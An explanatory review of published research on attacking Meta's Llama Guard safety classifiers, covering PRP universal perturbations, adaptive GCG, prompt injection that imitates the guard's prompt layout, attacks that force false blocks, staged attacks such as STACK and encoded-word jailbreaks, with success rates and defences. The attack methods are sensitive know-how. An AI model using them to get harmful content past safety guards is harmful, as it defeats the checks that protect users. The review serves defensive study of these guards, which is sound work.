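# Adversarial attacks on Meta's Llama Guard in published research

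## How Llama Guard works and how researchers measure attacks on it

Llama Guard is a family of language models that Meta has released since December 2023 to screen conversations with chatbots. It reads a user's request or the chatbot's answer and labels the text safe or unsafe. Developers run it next to the chatbot as a guard model, a separate model that produces only this label. The chatbot it protects is called the base model. Llama Guard is open-weight, so anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it on their own hardware. Since 2024, researchers, some of them at Meta, have published adversarial attacks on it, in which someone changes a harmful text to make Llama Guard label it safe.

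Developers usually train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak, which is a request reworded or extended so that the model answers anyway, can get around that training, so a guard model adds a second check. In *Llama Guard*, the paper that introduced the first version, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) explain why Meta did not reuse existing content moderation tools such as Google's Perspective API. Those tools did not distinguish what a user asks from what a chatbot replies. Each also enforced one fixed policy, and developers could not retrain them for their own purposes.

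### What goes in and what comes out

Developers give Llama Guard a plain-text prompt containing a list of hazard categories with descriptions, a conversation, an instruction to judge either the user's part or the chatbot's, and the format of the reply. The first version had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning.

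Llama Guard can judge a user's request, which is called prompt classification, or a chatbot's answer, which is called response classification. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The request is safe, but the answer is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for Llama Guard 4, developers must leave out the chatbot's answer for prompt classification but must include the user's request for response classification, since it supplies context.

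The guard's reply starts with "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability, and in the original Llama Guard both verdict words are single tokens. The verdict therefore depends on the probabilities at one position. A developer can take the likelier word as the verdict, or use the probability of "unsafe" as a score and choose a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but produces more false positives, meaning harmless text labeled unsafe.

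An attacker can therefore succeed by shifting those probabilities past the threshold, even if the text still looks harmful to a human reader. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) tested a later version directly in this way, by searching for changes to text or images that raised the probability of "safe".

A "safe" verdict means only that the guard found no violation of the listed categories. To teach the model to judge only by those categories, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated categories from the list during training and changed the correct label to "safe". If a developer removes a category, the guard can therefore label content in that category "safe" without any attack.

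Meta trained the first version of Llama Guard on a small dataset. Its in-house red team (people who probe models for weaknesses) labelled 13,997 requests and their answers, and Meta used three quarters of them for training. Only 89 of the requests fell under suicide and self-harm, and 166 under guns and illegal weapons. Inan and colleagues do not claim that their data cover the whole policy, and they warn of weaker performance outside English. Llama Guard therefore misses some harmful content even without an attack, which matters for the measures below.

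### The guarded chatbot

In a guarded chatbot, the base model writes an answer and the guard checks it. The user receives the answer if the guard classifies it as safe, and a refusal otherwise. A developer can also have the guard check prompts first, so that a request it flags never reaches the base model. In *Llama Protections*, Meta recommends filtering all inputs and outputs, and cautions that no single guardrail prevents every risk.

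This arrangement makes an attack harder than a test on the guard alone would suggest, because the attacker writes the request but not the answer. To get past response classification, an attacker needs the base model to produce a harmful answer that the guard accepts. For example, PRP, an attack described in the next section, finds text that misleads the guard and then induces the base model to include that text in its answer.

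### Versions

| Version | Release | Parameters | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | 7 billion | Separate prompt and response classification, with an editable list of categories |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | 8 billion | A newer base, Llama 3, and hazard categories from the MLCommons consortium |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | July 2024, with Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Eight languages, and checks for search and code-interpreter use |
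| Llama Guard 3 1B | September 2024, with Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | A text-only model small enough for phones and similar devices |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | September 2024, with Llama 3.2 | 11 billion | Requests that combine text with an image |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | 12 billion | One guard for both text and images |

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks for AI systems, has a taxonomy of 13 hazards, including violent crimes, defamation, privacy violations, indiscriminate weapons and false information about elections. The 8B version of Llama Guard 3 has a fourteenth category, code interpreter abuse, because Meta designed it to support Llama 3.1, which could search the web and run code, according to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*. Meta did not optimise the 1B version for that category, according to its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for Llama Guard 3. An attack result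 on "Llama Guard 3" can refer to any of three models with different sizes and inputs.

Meta announced Llama Guard 4, a single safeguard for text and images, in *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025). It can replace both the 8B and 11B models and runs on one graphics processor.

Llama Guard 4 appears to be the latest version. Meta's 2026 models are named Muse, and the developer site menu on Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page lists no newer Llama Guard, although the page links to several Muse models. (Llama Prompt Guard is a different tool that looks for jailbreaks and similar manipulation, whereas Llama Guard looks for harmful content.) The model card for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from August 2026, recommends "additional guardrails" but names no guard model, in the copy on Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* page. Meta's *Introducing Muse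 Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) cites extra safety training of the model itself and also mentions no guard model.

### What the attacker can see

Researchers classify attackers by their access to the guard. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights. An attacker with black-box access can only send text to the guard and see its output. An attacker with no access can't query the guard at all, so they have to develop the attack on another model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the guard.

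An attacker can get white-box access to Llama Guard by downloading it, whereas for most commercial systems this would require a theft or a leak. The attacker can then calculate how each small edit to a text or an image would change the probability of "safe", keep the edits that help, and repeat this as often as time and hardware allow. Because this happens on the attacker's own machine, the operator of the target chatbot cannot see the thousands of failed attempts. Chi and colleagues assumed full white-box access in their tests because Meta had already published the architecture and the weights.

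The assumption can still overstate what an attacker knows about a particular chatbot. Its developer may have retrained the guard, rewritten its categories or changed its threshold, which would make the downloaded copy different from the one in use. The attacker also may not see the text the guard is judging. Chi and colleagues optimised their attacks on response classification with knowledge of the harmful answer, but they note that a real system would hide an answer once the guard had flagged it. They regard their results as a reasonable upper bound on the guard's vulnerability in practice.

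A universal perturbation is one fixed piece of text that changes a model's classification of many different inputs, so an attacker doesn't need to know each input in advance. Finding one can take a lot of computation, but the attacker only has to do it once and can then reuse or share the text.

When Inan and colleagues released the first version, they also warned that because the guard is itself a language model, it might be open to "prompt injection attacks that could alter or bypass its intended use". In a prompt injection, someone places instructions inside material that a model is supposed to process, and the model follows them. Llama Guard is exposed to this because it receives its own instructions and the conversation under review together, as text. The paper describes a red-teaming exercise with outside contractors, but in connection with a different danger, that people might use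 the guard as a chatbot and get harmful text out of it. Meta published its robustness tests later, with the vision model.

### Three measures of success

Researchers report the success of attacks in three main ways, which can give quite different percentages for the same experiment. If the guard flags 80 of 100 harmful requests before any attack, its miss rate, the share of all harmful items that it classifies as safe, is 20%.

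An attacker now alters the requests, and the guard passes 40 of the 80 it used to flag. The bypass rate counts only items that the guard normally flags, so it is 40 out of 80, or 50%. The miss rate counts all the requests, so it rises from 20% to 60%, because the 20 that passed before still pass and 40 more now do too. In general, if *m* is the original miss rate and *b* the bypass rate, the miss rate under attack is *m* + *b*(1 − *m*), provided the attack does not make the guard flag items it used to miss.

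Neither figure measures whether anyone obtained a harmful answer. Suppose the base model answers 30 of the 60 requests that pass and refuses the rest. The end-to-end attack success rate, the share of all harmful requests that get a harmful answer despite both the base model and the guard, is then 30%.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate | 40 of the 80 requests normally flagged | 50% |
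| Miss rate under attack | 60 of all 100 requests | 60% |
| End-to-end attack success rate | 30 of all 100 requests | 30% |

In the example, the guard checks only requests. If it also checked the 30 answers and stopped 20 of them, end-to-end success would fall to 10%. Text that misleads the guard may also confuse the base model or make it refuse.

These figures need to be read alongside false positive rates, because a guard that flagged everything would have a miss rate of zero and no practical use. Chi and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3 Vision with GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, which they instructed to act as a guard. When classifying requests, GPT-4o caught 84% of the harmful ones and Llama Guard caught 62%. But GPT-4o also flagged 49% of the harmless requests, compared with 5% for Llama Guard.

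### Why figures from different papers do not form a ranking

As the example shows, a bypass rate of 50% in one paper and a miss rate of 60% in another may describe the same result. Converting one into the other requires the guard's miss rate without an attack, which depends heavily on the test set. The figures in Chi and colleagues' paper imply that Llama Guard 3 Vision, when not under attack, missed about 38% of harmful requests in Meta's internal benchmark. It missed 21% in a set of 100 harmful conversations with images and 4% in a set of 100 without images. An attack that produced a miss rate of 40% would therefore have raised the rate by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 36 on the third. These results cover one model on one task and come from one group of researchers.

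Part of the variation comes from disagreement about what counts as harmful. Inan and colleagues observe that models are difficult to compare because there is no standard taxonomy and each dataset follows its own. On prompt classification, where a perfect score is 1, the original Llama Guard scored 0.945 on Meta's own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a public collection of real conversations that other researchers had labelled by their own definitions. A guard that appears to miss an item in a dataset with different definitions may be applying its own policy correctly.

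The number of attempts can matter as much as the quality of the attack. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries up to 20 times per request will succeed on about 64% of requests. Small test sets also make results uncertain. With 100 test items, a measured rate of 60% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so a five-point gap between two papers may be due to chance.

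Studies also differ in which version of Llama Guard they test, what access the attacker has, and which person or model judges whether an answer is harmful. Some run adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, while others take jailbreaks written for unguarded chatbots and record how many the guard catches. A low success rate for these existing jailbreaks is weak evidence that the guard would stop an adaptive attack. Comparisons between attacks are more reliable within a single study that runs them all on the same guard, with the same test items and the same limit on attempts.

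## Attacks designed against the guard itself

Jailbreaks written for unguarded chatbots often fail once a guard checks the answers, because the answer to a harmful request still looks harmful. An attacker who expects a guard has to mislead both the chatbot and the guard. Two months after Meta released Llama Guard, *PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) described an attack that does this.

### Getting misleading text into the chatbot's answer

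In PRP's setting, the guard checks only the chatbot's answer, which makes it difficult to search for a single request that fools both models. The usual search methods calculate how a small change to the input would shift the final output. They can't do that here because the chatbot generates its whole answer before the guard checks it, and each token in that answer is a discrete choice.

PRP therefore splits the problem into two conditions. The first is that a universal perturbation *u* exists which makes the guard label any answer safe if the answer begins with *u*. The second is that the attacker can add some text *e* to a request so that the base model begins its answer with *u* and then carries on as it would have done anyway. If *G* is the guard's label and *M* is the base model's answer, the conditions are:

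- *G*(*u* + *r*) = safe, for any answer *r*
- *M*(*e* + *x*) = *u* + *M*(*x*), for any request *x*

If both conditions always held, then *G*(*M*(*e* + *x*)) = *G*(*u* + *M*(*x*)) = safe, and the guard would pass every answer. In practice each condition holds only some of the time, and the attack works when both do.

To find *u*, Mangaokar and colleagues took a small set of harmful answers and changed the added text piece by piece, keeping changes that raised the guard's probability of a "safe" label. For the second condition, they relied on language models' tendency to continue patterns in their prompts, which requires no access to the base model. The attacker still has to start with a request that the base model would answer if it had no guard, so PRP does not replace a jailbreak.

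A longer *u* has more influence on the guard's label but is harder for the base model to copy exactly, which the attack requires. If a model copied each token correctly 99% of the time, it would reproduce a 10-token text on about 90% of attempts and a 100-token text on about 37%. Mangaokar and colleagues measured both effects, using another model as the guard, and found that an intermediate length worked best.

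### How much protection Llama Guard still gave

The tests used the first version of Llama Guard and three base models without safety training, which stand in for an already jailbroken chatbot. The table gives the end-to-end attack success rate on harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set.

| Base model | No guard | Llama Guard, no attack | Llama Guard, white-box PRP | Llama Guard, black-box PRP |
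|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 48% | 91% | 93% |
| WizardLM 7B Uncensored | 57% | 27% | 82% | 86% |
| WizardLM Falcon 7B Uncensored | 79% | 42% | 91% | 89% |

Llama Guard stopped about half of the harmful answers without an attack, but few of them under attack. The black-box attack, which tried random changes and compared the guard's output probabilities, worked about as well as the version that used the weights to calculate the best changes. Keeping a similar guard's weights secret would therefore do little to protect it if attackers could still see its output probabilities.

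A guard that performs better on ordinary harmful text is not necessarily harder to attack. When Mangaokar and colleagues used Llama 2 70B, a general-purpose chatbot, as the guard, it let through 8% to 17% of harmful answers from the same three base models. White-box PRP raised that share to between 83% and 98%.

The paper concludes from results like these that guard models add little safety, but the evidence for Llama Guard is weaker than the table suggests. With WizardLM 7B, the success rate was 82% with both the attack and the guard, and 57% with neither. A guard cannot make a chatbot more harmful, so the attack text must also have made the base model more willing to answer, as Mangaokar and colleagues suggest. A fair comparison would use the same attack text with no guard, but the paper doesn't report that figure. Llama Guard may still have been stopping a meaningful share of answers.

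The paper also states that PRP always matches or exceeds the original jailbreak's success rate against an unguarded model, but its results include an exception. GCG, an automated jailbreak that searches for text to add to a request, succeeded on 90% of requests to an unguarded Vicuna 33B. When PRP was added and either Llama 2 70B or Vicuna itself was the guard, the success rate was between 55% and 73%.

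The scoring method adds more uncertainty. Mangaokar and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of a fixed list of refusal phrases, so even a rambling or useless answer could qualify. This could inflate the attack's measured success rate. It could also make Llama Guard look worse without an attack, since some of the answers it passed may have been harmless.

The paper also did not test Llama Guard against an attacker with no access to it. In its no-access tests of other guards, perturbations found on other models beat Llama 2 70B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, with success rates of 53% to 85% on the same kind of base model. The missing test matters mainly for developers who have retrained Llama Guard and kept their version private.

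### Adding a check on the request

Llama Guard judged only answers in these tests, whereas Meta recommends checking requests as well. A PRP request has to carry both the misleading text and the material that gets the base model to copy it, which makes it look unusual. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, argue that a filter on requests could easily block it, and they designed their own attack to beat filters on both requests and answers. Their objection is plausible, but the PRP experiments did not test it. The text optimised to mislead the guard might also mislead it when it judges the request.

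An attacker with the guard's weights can also directly target its check on requests. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, using 50 harmful requests and two versions of GCG. When the ordinary version searched only for text that would make the chatbot begin a harmful answer, Llama Guard 3 8B flagged all of the requests and Llama Guard 4 flagged 91.7%. When the adaptive version also searched for text that lowered the guard's harm score, Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 2% and Llama Guard 4 flagged none.

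Both guards would have looked strong if tested only with the ordinary version. Lee and colleagues suggest that a separate guard is easy to beat this way because an attacker can mislead it without much changing the attack's effect on the chatbot. Their own defence, which detects warning signs in the chatbot's output probabilities, still flagged 48% under an adaptive attack. These percentages are not end-to-end success rates, so they cannot be compared with the figures in the PRP table.

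### Making the guard judge the wrong text

PRP and the adaptive version of GCG search for odd strings that shift a guard's probabilities. Prompt injection, which Inan and colleagues had warned about, is a simpler method.

Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, tested an attack that leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds text imitating the layout of the guard's own prompt. The added text has a harmless passage in the position where the material to be judged normally goes. The guard appears to judge that passage and answers "safe", so the application forwards everything, including the harmful request, to the chatbot. The attacker doesn't need access to the guard's weights or scores.

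Kanwat first studied Shieldstral, a guard model from Mistral AI, in an experiment with predictions registered in advance. The attack got the guard to pass all 75 requests it had previously flagged, while telling the guard to disregard the request worked on none of them. In a smaller follow-up, swapping the harmless passage for a harmful one stopped the attack completely. This supports the idea that the guard was judging the wrong text, since a guard persuaded to ignore its task should have passed the requests with either passage.

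The results for Llama Guard 3 1B are less clear. It flagged 374 of 600 harmful items before any attack, and the table gives bypass rates on those 374.

| What the attacker added | Bypass rate |
|---|---|
| An instruction to the guard, without a new passage to judge (strongest version) | 2.9% |
| Imitation of the guard's layout with a harmful passage (strongest version) | 11.1% |
| Harmless text with no imitation | 41.2% |
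| Imitation of the guard's layout with a harmless passage (strongest version) | 100% |

Kanwat tried 52 types of attack and then picked the strongest, which can exaggerate a result. That matters little here because an attack type chosen before the test also got all 374 items past the guard, and 44 of the 52 types got more than half of them past it.

The 41.2% is harder to explain as the guard judging the wrong task, because plain harmless text contains no second task. Similar text cleared only 4.3% on Shieldstral. Llama Guard 3 1B seems to give too much weight to whatever comes last, and imitating its layout makes the attack work almost every time. Kanwat also points out that Llama Guard 3's standard prompt asks it to assess only the last user message. An attacker who can forge a new last message is therefore partly exploiting the wording of the task.

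Llama Guard 3 1B missed 37.7% of the harmful items without any attack. If those items still pass when an attacker adds text, the miss rate rises to about 63% with plain harmless text and to 100% with the strongest imitation. Kanwat did not measure end-to-end success.

The evidence on Llama Guard 4 comes from a test of 30 harmful requests, sent through an outside company's service. The guard flagged 29 of them normally but passed all 29 under attack. A plain statement that the content was safe got none of them past the guard. With so few requests, the true bypass rate could be as low as about 88%. The cause is also uncertain. The guard may have classified the harmless passage, or the imitation may have broken the formatting that the service applied before the text reached the guard. If it broke the formatting, the result might not hold for developers who run Llama Guard 4 directly.

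### Retraining the guard

Kanwat's defence is to retrain the guard so that added text can't lower the harm score. During training, the guard learns to score a whole text at least as high as the original guard would score its most harmful part. A harmful request followed by a harmless passage should then score at least as high as the request alone.

On Llama Guard 3 1B, this cut the average bypass rate from 82.0% to 2.5% for types of attack that Kanwat had left out of training. The test was easier because it reused the harmless passages and some other wording from training. Kanwat ran a stricter version with new wording on Shieldstral, and the bypass rate fell from 75.0% to between 0.8% and 1.6%.

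Retraining barely changed how Llama Guard 3 1B handled ordinary text. It caught about 58% of harmful items both before and after, and its false positive rate fell from 16.9% to 15.0%. But on harmless text that contained the same imitation of the guard's layout, its false positive rate rose from 2.4% to 22.5%. The corresponding rise for Shieldstral was from 0.2% to 0.7%, and Kanwat could not explain the difference. How much this matters depends on the application, since few people send a chatbot text laid out like a guard's prompt, but developers who are testing or discussing guard models might do so often.

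Kanwat found a more serious limit by letting an attacker adapt to the retrained Shieldstral. An automated search with access to the guard's score and a few hundred attempts per item beat the guard on 47 of 50 items. It succeeded mostly by arranging the added text in a way that was rare in the training data. On 26 of the 47, the same kind of search also succeeded using harmless text with no imitation. Kanwat did not run this search on the retrained Llama Guard, so the 2.5% figure measures how it handles attacks resembling those in its training and is little evidence of how it would handle an attacker who adapts.

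An outsider may not be able to see the score of a guard that an operator has retrained privately. In October 2026, Kanwat reported the attack to the vendors of the five guards in the main benchmark, including Meta. None had replied when the paper appeared.

### Making the guard block harmless requests

An attacker can also make a guard reject requests that should pass. This can make a chatbot unusable for the targeted users, though it does not help anyone obtain harmful content. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) consider an attacker who inserts a short piece of text into the template that a user's software wraps around each request, which causes the guard to block the user's ordinary questions. The attacker might do this by exploiting a flaw in the software or by offering the user a tampered template.

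The text is harder to spot if it is short and not obviously threatening. Zhang and colleagues started with harmful text that the guard already flagged, then used an automated search to shorten it and obscure its meaning while keeping the "unsafe" verdict. They tested the resulting text on general questions, programming, mathematics, logic and reading tasks. The table gives the share of harmless requests that each guard blocked in the white-box tests.

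| Where the text sits in the request | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | 96.3% | 97.2% | 98.8% |
| Beginning | 68.0% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| Random position | 53.5% | 79.6% | 83.5% |
| End, with a list of toxic words banned | 81.3% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| Random position, with the same words banned | 39.3% | 64.8% | 81.8% |

Llama Guard 3 still blocked 97.6% of requests when the attack avoided the listed words and the text came at the end (last two rows). For this model, that result largely addresses the objection that a guard is arguably doing its job when it flags a request containing leftover toxic words.

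Zhang and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard became more vulnerable to this attack as Meta developed it. The figures support that, although the gap between versions is small when the text comes at the end and much larger when it comes elsewhere. The cause is unclear from these figures because Meta changed the underlying model, the training data and the hazard categories between versions. The trend therefore need not mean that better detection of harm brings more false alarms.

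With only black-box access, the attack still made Llama Guard 3 block 85.1% of requests with the text at the end and 51.3% with the text in a random position. Text optimised on Llama Guard 3 transferred less reliably to other models, causing Llama Guard 2 to block 65.8% of requests, the original Llama Guard 27.8% and GPT-4o 0.7%. Longer user requests were harder to block. Zhang and colleagues tried two existing defences. These reduced the attack's success, but the guards then caught less than 30% of harmful text and flagged more than 10% of normal harmless text.

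The main practical obstacle is getting the text into someone else's requests. An attacker who can edit files on a user's computer has many other ways to cause trouble, though blocked requests may be harder to trace than a program that crashes. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, avoid this obstacle by using images. Their attacker alters harmless photographs in ways meant to be too slight to notice, posts them online and waits for people to use them in their own requests.

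This attacker does not know what text will accompany the image, so Shi and colleagues altered each photograph to make the guard's internal representation of it resemble those of a broad collection of unsafe images. They tested Llama Guard 3 Vision with two sets of 100 everyday photographs and realistic requests written for each image. The guard passed every combination before the photographs were altered, but afterwards flagged 82.8% in one set and 84.3% in the other. The attacker could also choose which category of harm the guard reported. In a separate test, the guard labelled 80.6% of harmless requests as violent crimes.

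Compressing or blurring the images, as many services already do, helped only a little. In a test with smaller changes to the photographs, the attack's success rate fell from 78.4% to between 61.4% and 71.2%, depending on the method. Switching to a different guard helped far more, since images made for one of the four guards tested fooled the others at most 3.7% of the time. The attack is therefore mainly a threat to services using a guard whose weights the attacker also has, such as an unmodified Llama Guard 3 Vision.

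## Chatbot jailbreaks that also pass Llama Guard

A jailbreak written without a guard in mind can still get past Llama Guard. The chatbot and the guard receive the same request, and both learned to recognize harmful requests from examples, so rewording a request to look less like those examples can mislead both. An attacker might present a request for dangerous information as preparation for a safety course. If the chatbot accepts that framing, it may write its answer like course material, with warnings and a professional tone. This makes the answer look more harmless than it is, which helps it pass response classification too.

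The best evidence that chatbot jailbreaks can also get past Llama Guard comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who work mainly at the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute. They tested three existing jailbreaks on several guards under the same conditions.

### Three existing jailbreaks

The base model was Qwen3-14B, an open-weight chatbot from Alibaba. In each test, one guard checked both requests and answers. The harmful requests came from two datasets. StrongREJECT has 313 requests on topics such as violence, illegal goods and disinformation. ClearHarm has requests about weapons, chosen because a chatbot could not fulfil them without giving information that might cause severe harm.

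In persuasive rewording, a language model paraphrases the request using techniques such as logical argument or an appeal to authority. Rewriting and nesting also rephrases the request, then places it inside an ordinary task such as completing a piece of code. The third attack makes random changes to the request's characters. The attacks had 40, 200 and 1,000 attempts per request respectively, and an attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. An attempt worked only if GPT-4o gave the answer full marks for being convincing and specific, which is a much stricter test than the list of refusal phrases in the PRP study.

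The table gives end-to-end attack success rates. The last column is for a guard that McKenzie and colleagues made by giving Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model, instructions and worked examples for spotting dangerous text.

| Dataset and attack | No guard | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 | Prompted Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearHarm, persuasive rewording | 99% | 77% | 84% | 0% |
| ClearHarm, rewriting and nesting | 100% | 42% | 28% | 0% |
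| ClearHarm, random character changes | 62% | 3% | 4% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT, persuasive rewording | 65% | 47% | 57% | 12% |
| StrongREJECT, rewriting and nesting | 76% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT, random character changes | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both versions of Llama Guard stopped nearly all the attacks that only changed characters, but they offered little protection against persuasive rewording. But with 40 independent attempts per request, a success rate of under 4% per attempt would be enough to produce the 77%. An operator who notices and blocks repeated attempts could therefore stop more attacks than the table shows.

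The test differed from ordinary use of Llama Guard in two ways. McKenzie and colleagues set every guard's thresholds so that the system refused 15% of benign requests, a rate they call impractically high for most applications. More practical settings would let more attacks through. The guards also judged each answer without seeing the request, whereas Meta tells developers to include it. McKenzie and colleagues left it out so that text that misled the check on the request could not also mislead the check on the answer. Omitting the request may have helped Llama Guard by removing the misleading text, or hurt it by removing context.

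They suggest that persuasive rewording works because many harmful requests are dual-use. The information also has legitimate uses, so the request can look benign and the answer ethical. This fits Gemma 2, which let through 12% of the StrongREJECT requests but none from ClearHarm, where the requests are not dual-use. It does not fit Llama Guard, which let through more from ClearHarm than from StrongREJECT. Llama Guard seems to have missed these requests because of how they were framed, even when the information had no obvious innocent purpose. Gaps in its categories are unlikely to explain all of the misses, since some involved indiscriminate weapons, which its categories cover.

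Llama Guard 4 let through more persuasive requests than Llama Guard 3 on both datasets, and the ten-point gap on StrongREJECT is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But Llama Guard 4 was better at stopping rewriting and nesting on ClearHarm. McKenzie and colleagues do not explain the differences.

### Why the Gemma 2 guard did better

The Gemma 2 guard has 9 billion parameters, between the sizes of the two Llama Guard models, so a guard does not need to be larger to resist persuasive rewording. Part of its advantage may come from its instructions. McKenzie and colleagues told it to ignore the user's stated context or intent and judge only whether the information was dangerous. One of their worked examples was a harmful request presented as an academic exercise, much like the persuasive attack. Llama Guard's prompt can also be edited, so similar instructions might improve its results, although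 its training on a fixed format could limit the benefit.

The same method worked less well with an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which let through 1% of the persuasive requests on ClearHarm but 33% on StrongREJECT. ShieldGemma, a guard that Google trained from the same Gemma 2 model, let through 13% and 24%, respectively.

McKenzie and colleagues then designed STACK (short for "staged attack"), an adaptive attack on the Gemma 2 guard. It defeats one part of the system at a time. Persuasive rewording gets the base model to answer. An automated search then finds a universal perturbation that gets the reworded requests past the input check. Another search finds text that, as in PRP, gets the answer past the output check when the base model repeats it. The attacker sees no scores or weights, but can tell which part of the system blocked a failed request.

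The best of four versions of STACK succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm requests, compared with none for persuasive rewording alone. The searches cost about $1,000 in computing time, not counting earlier experiments to find settings that worked. The added text made the base model less likely to give a useful answer, so the success rate was below the 99% that persuasive rewording achieved with no guard.

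STACK, an adaptive attack, raised the success rate against the Gemma 2 guard above 0%, but the guard still made attacks take much more work. On the same dataset, persuasive rewording alone succeeded more often against Llama Guard than STACK did against Gemma 2.

### What this means for layered guards

Checking both requests and answers gives the most protection when the two checks make different mistakes. Suppose a guard misses half of an attacker's requests and half of the harmful answers. A quarter of the attacks get past both checks if the mistakes are independent, but close to half could if the same framing causes both mistakes. Persuasive rewording can affect both the request and the answer, so checking both with Llama Guard may add less protection than the two error rates would imply if they were independent.

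McKenzie and colleagues recommend hiding which component blocked a request, because STACK uses this information to get past the stages one at a time. A developer can make all refusals look alike, for example by having the base model write them. Response times can also reveal which stage blocked a request, so the system should run every request through every stage, even after one has flagged it. Ordinary persuasive rewording doesn't need this feedback, so these measures would not stop it.

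The researchers also tested a version of STACK for attackers who cannot tell which component blocked them. They searched for the misleading text on a simpler set of filters built from Qwen3, then used it against the Gemma 2 guard. The attack succeeded on 33% of ClearHarm requests, and the search cost about $30. To save time, they chose the best text by testing it on the separate parts of the target, which gave the attack somewhat more access than a true outsider would have.

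To make such transfer harder, they advise developers to keep guards and their close relatives private, and to train them on private data. A developer who uses an unmodified Llama Guard cannot follow this advice, because its weights are public. Checking answers as the chatbot writes them may also help. The transferred attack put its misleading text at the end of the answer, so the check would reach the harmful part first.

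### Disguised words

In *BitBypass*, Nakka and Saxena (2025) tested a jailbreak that hides a sensitive word by replacing it with an encoded form for the chatbot to decode. Five chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave harmful answers to between 48% and 78% of requests. They also sent the disguised requests to five guards, including the first three versions of Llama Guard, and describe Llama Guard 2 and 3 as robust to the attack.

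Each guard passed between 0% and 18% of the harmful requests without the disguise, depending on the dataset. The disguise raised that range to between 22% and 93%. Llama Guard 2 and 3 did better than the other guards, but each must still have let through at least 22% of the disguised requests. The experiment measured only whether requests passed the guard, and nobody had adjusted the disguise to mislead it.

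The result is still consistent with STACK, where Llama Guard 3 and 4 also handled random character changes well. One possible reason is that disguising a word leaves the rest of the request intact, and the disguise itself may look suspicious. Persuasive rewording, by contrast, changes the apparent purpose of the whole request.

### Public and newly written prompts

A guard may score well on a published dataset partly because it was trained on that dataset or on similar text. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried to measure this effect by comparing ten guards, including two versions of Llama Guard 3, on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones.

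| Measure | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 21.8% | 57.6% |
| Harmless prompts passed | 97.3% | 64.1% |
| Correct labels, public prompts | 51.1% | 60.9% |
| Correct labels, new prompts | 24.8% | 51.0% |

The 8B model detected harmful prompts poorly in both sets, with no clear drop on the new ones. Working back from the totals, it flagged 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% to 27% of the harmful new ones. Its overall accuracy halves on the new prompts, which Young treats as a failure to generalise. But the model passes almost all harmless prompts, and the public set's larger share of them raises its score there. The totals imply that about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones.

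The same calculation for the 1B model gives 58% to 59% on public prompts and 47% to 55% on new ones. Young suggests smaller guards may generalise better. The 1B model flagged more of the harmful text, but it also flagged more than a third of the harmless prompts, so its advantage may come largely from flagging more text overall.

Some of the prompts are also questionable tests of Llama Guard. The examples labelled as attacks include an emotional plea for a late refund and instructions telling a chatbot to drop its rules, with no harmful question attached. Neither clearly violates Llama Guard's hazard categories, and Meta offers Prompt Guard to detect instructions like these. About three quarters of the harmful prompts came from two collections of jailbreaks, which may explain why the 8B model did much worse here than on plain harmful requests.

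### Comparisons by the makers of new guards

Two papers from 2026 compare Llama Guard with their authors' own guards. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that asks a language model to score how harmful and how harmless a request is, then combines the scores. Zhang, Hu and colleagues probably tested the first version of Llama Guard, since they cite its 2023 paper and its memory use in most of their tests fits a 7-billion-parameter model.

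The table shows their results for Vicuna 13B, an older chatbot with relatively weak safety training. Here Llama Guard checked only the requests.

| Attack | Prompts that passed Llama Guard | End-to-end success, no guard | End-to-end success, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected online | 56% | 47% | 19% |
| GCG | 39% | 89% | 37% |
| AutoDAN, an automated search for readable jailbreaks | 75% | 66% | 47% |
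| Requests split into parts | 84% | 78% | 64% |
| Requests in Bengali | 95% | 25% | 25% |
| Harmful goal spread over several messages | 99.8% | 24% | 24% |

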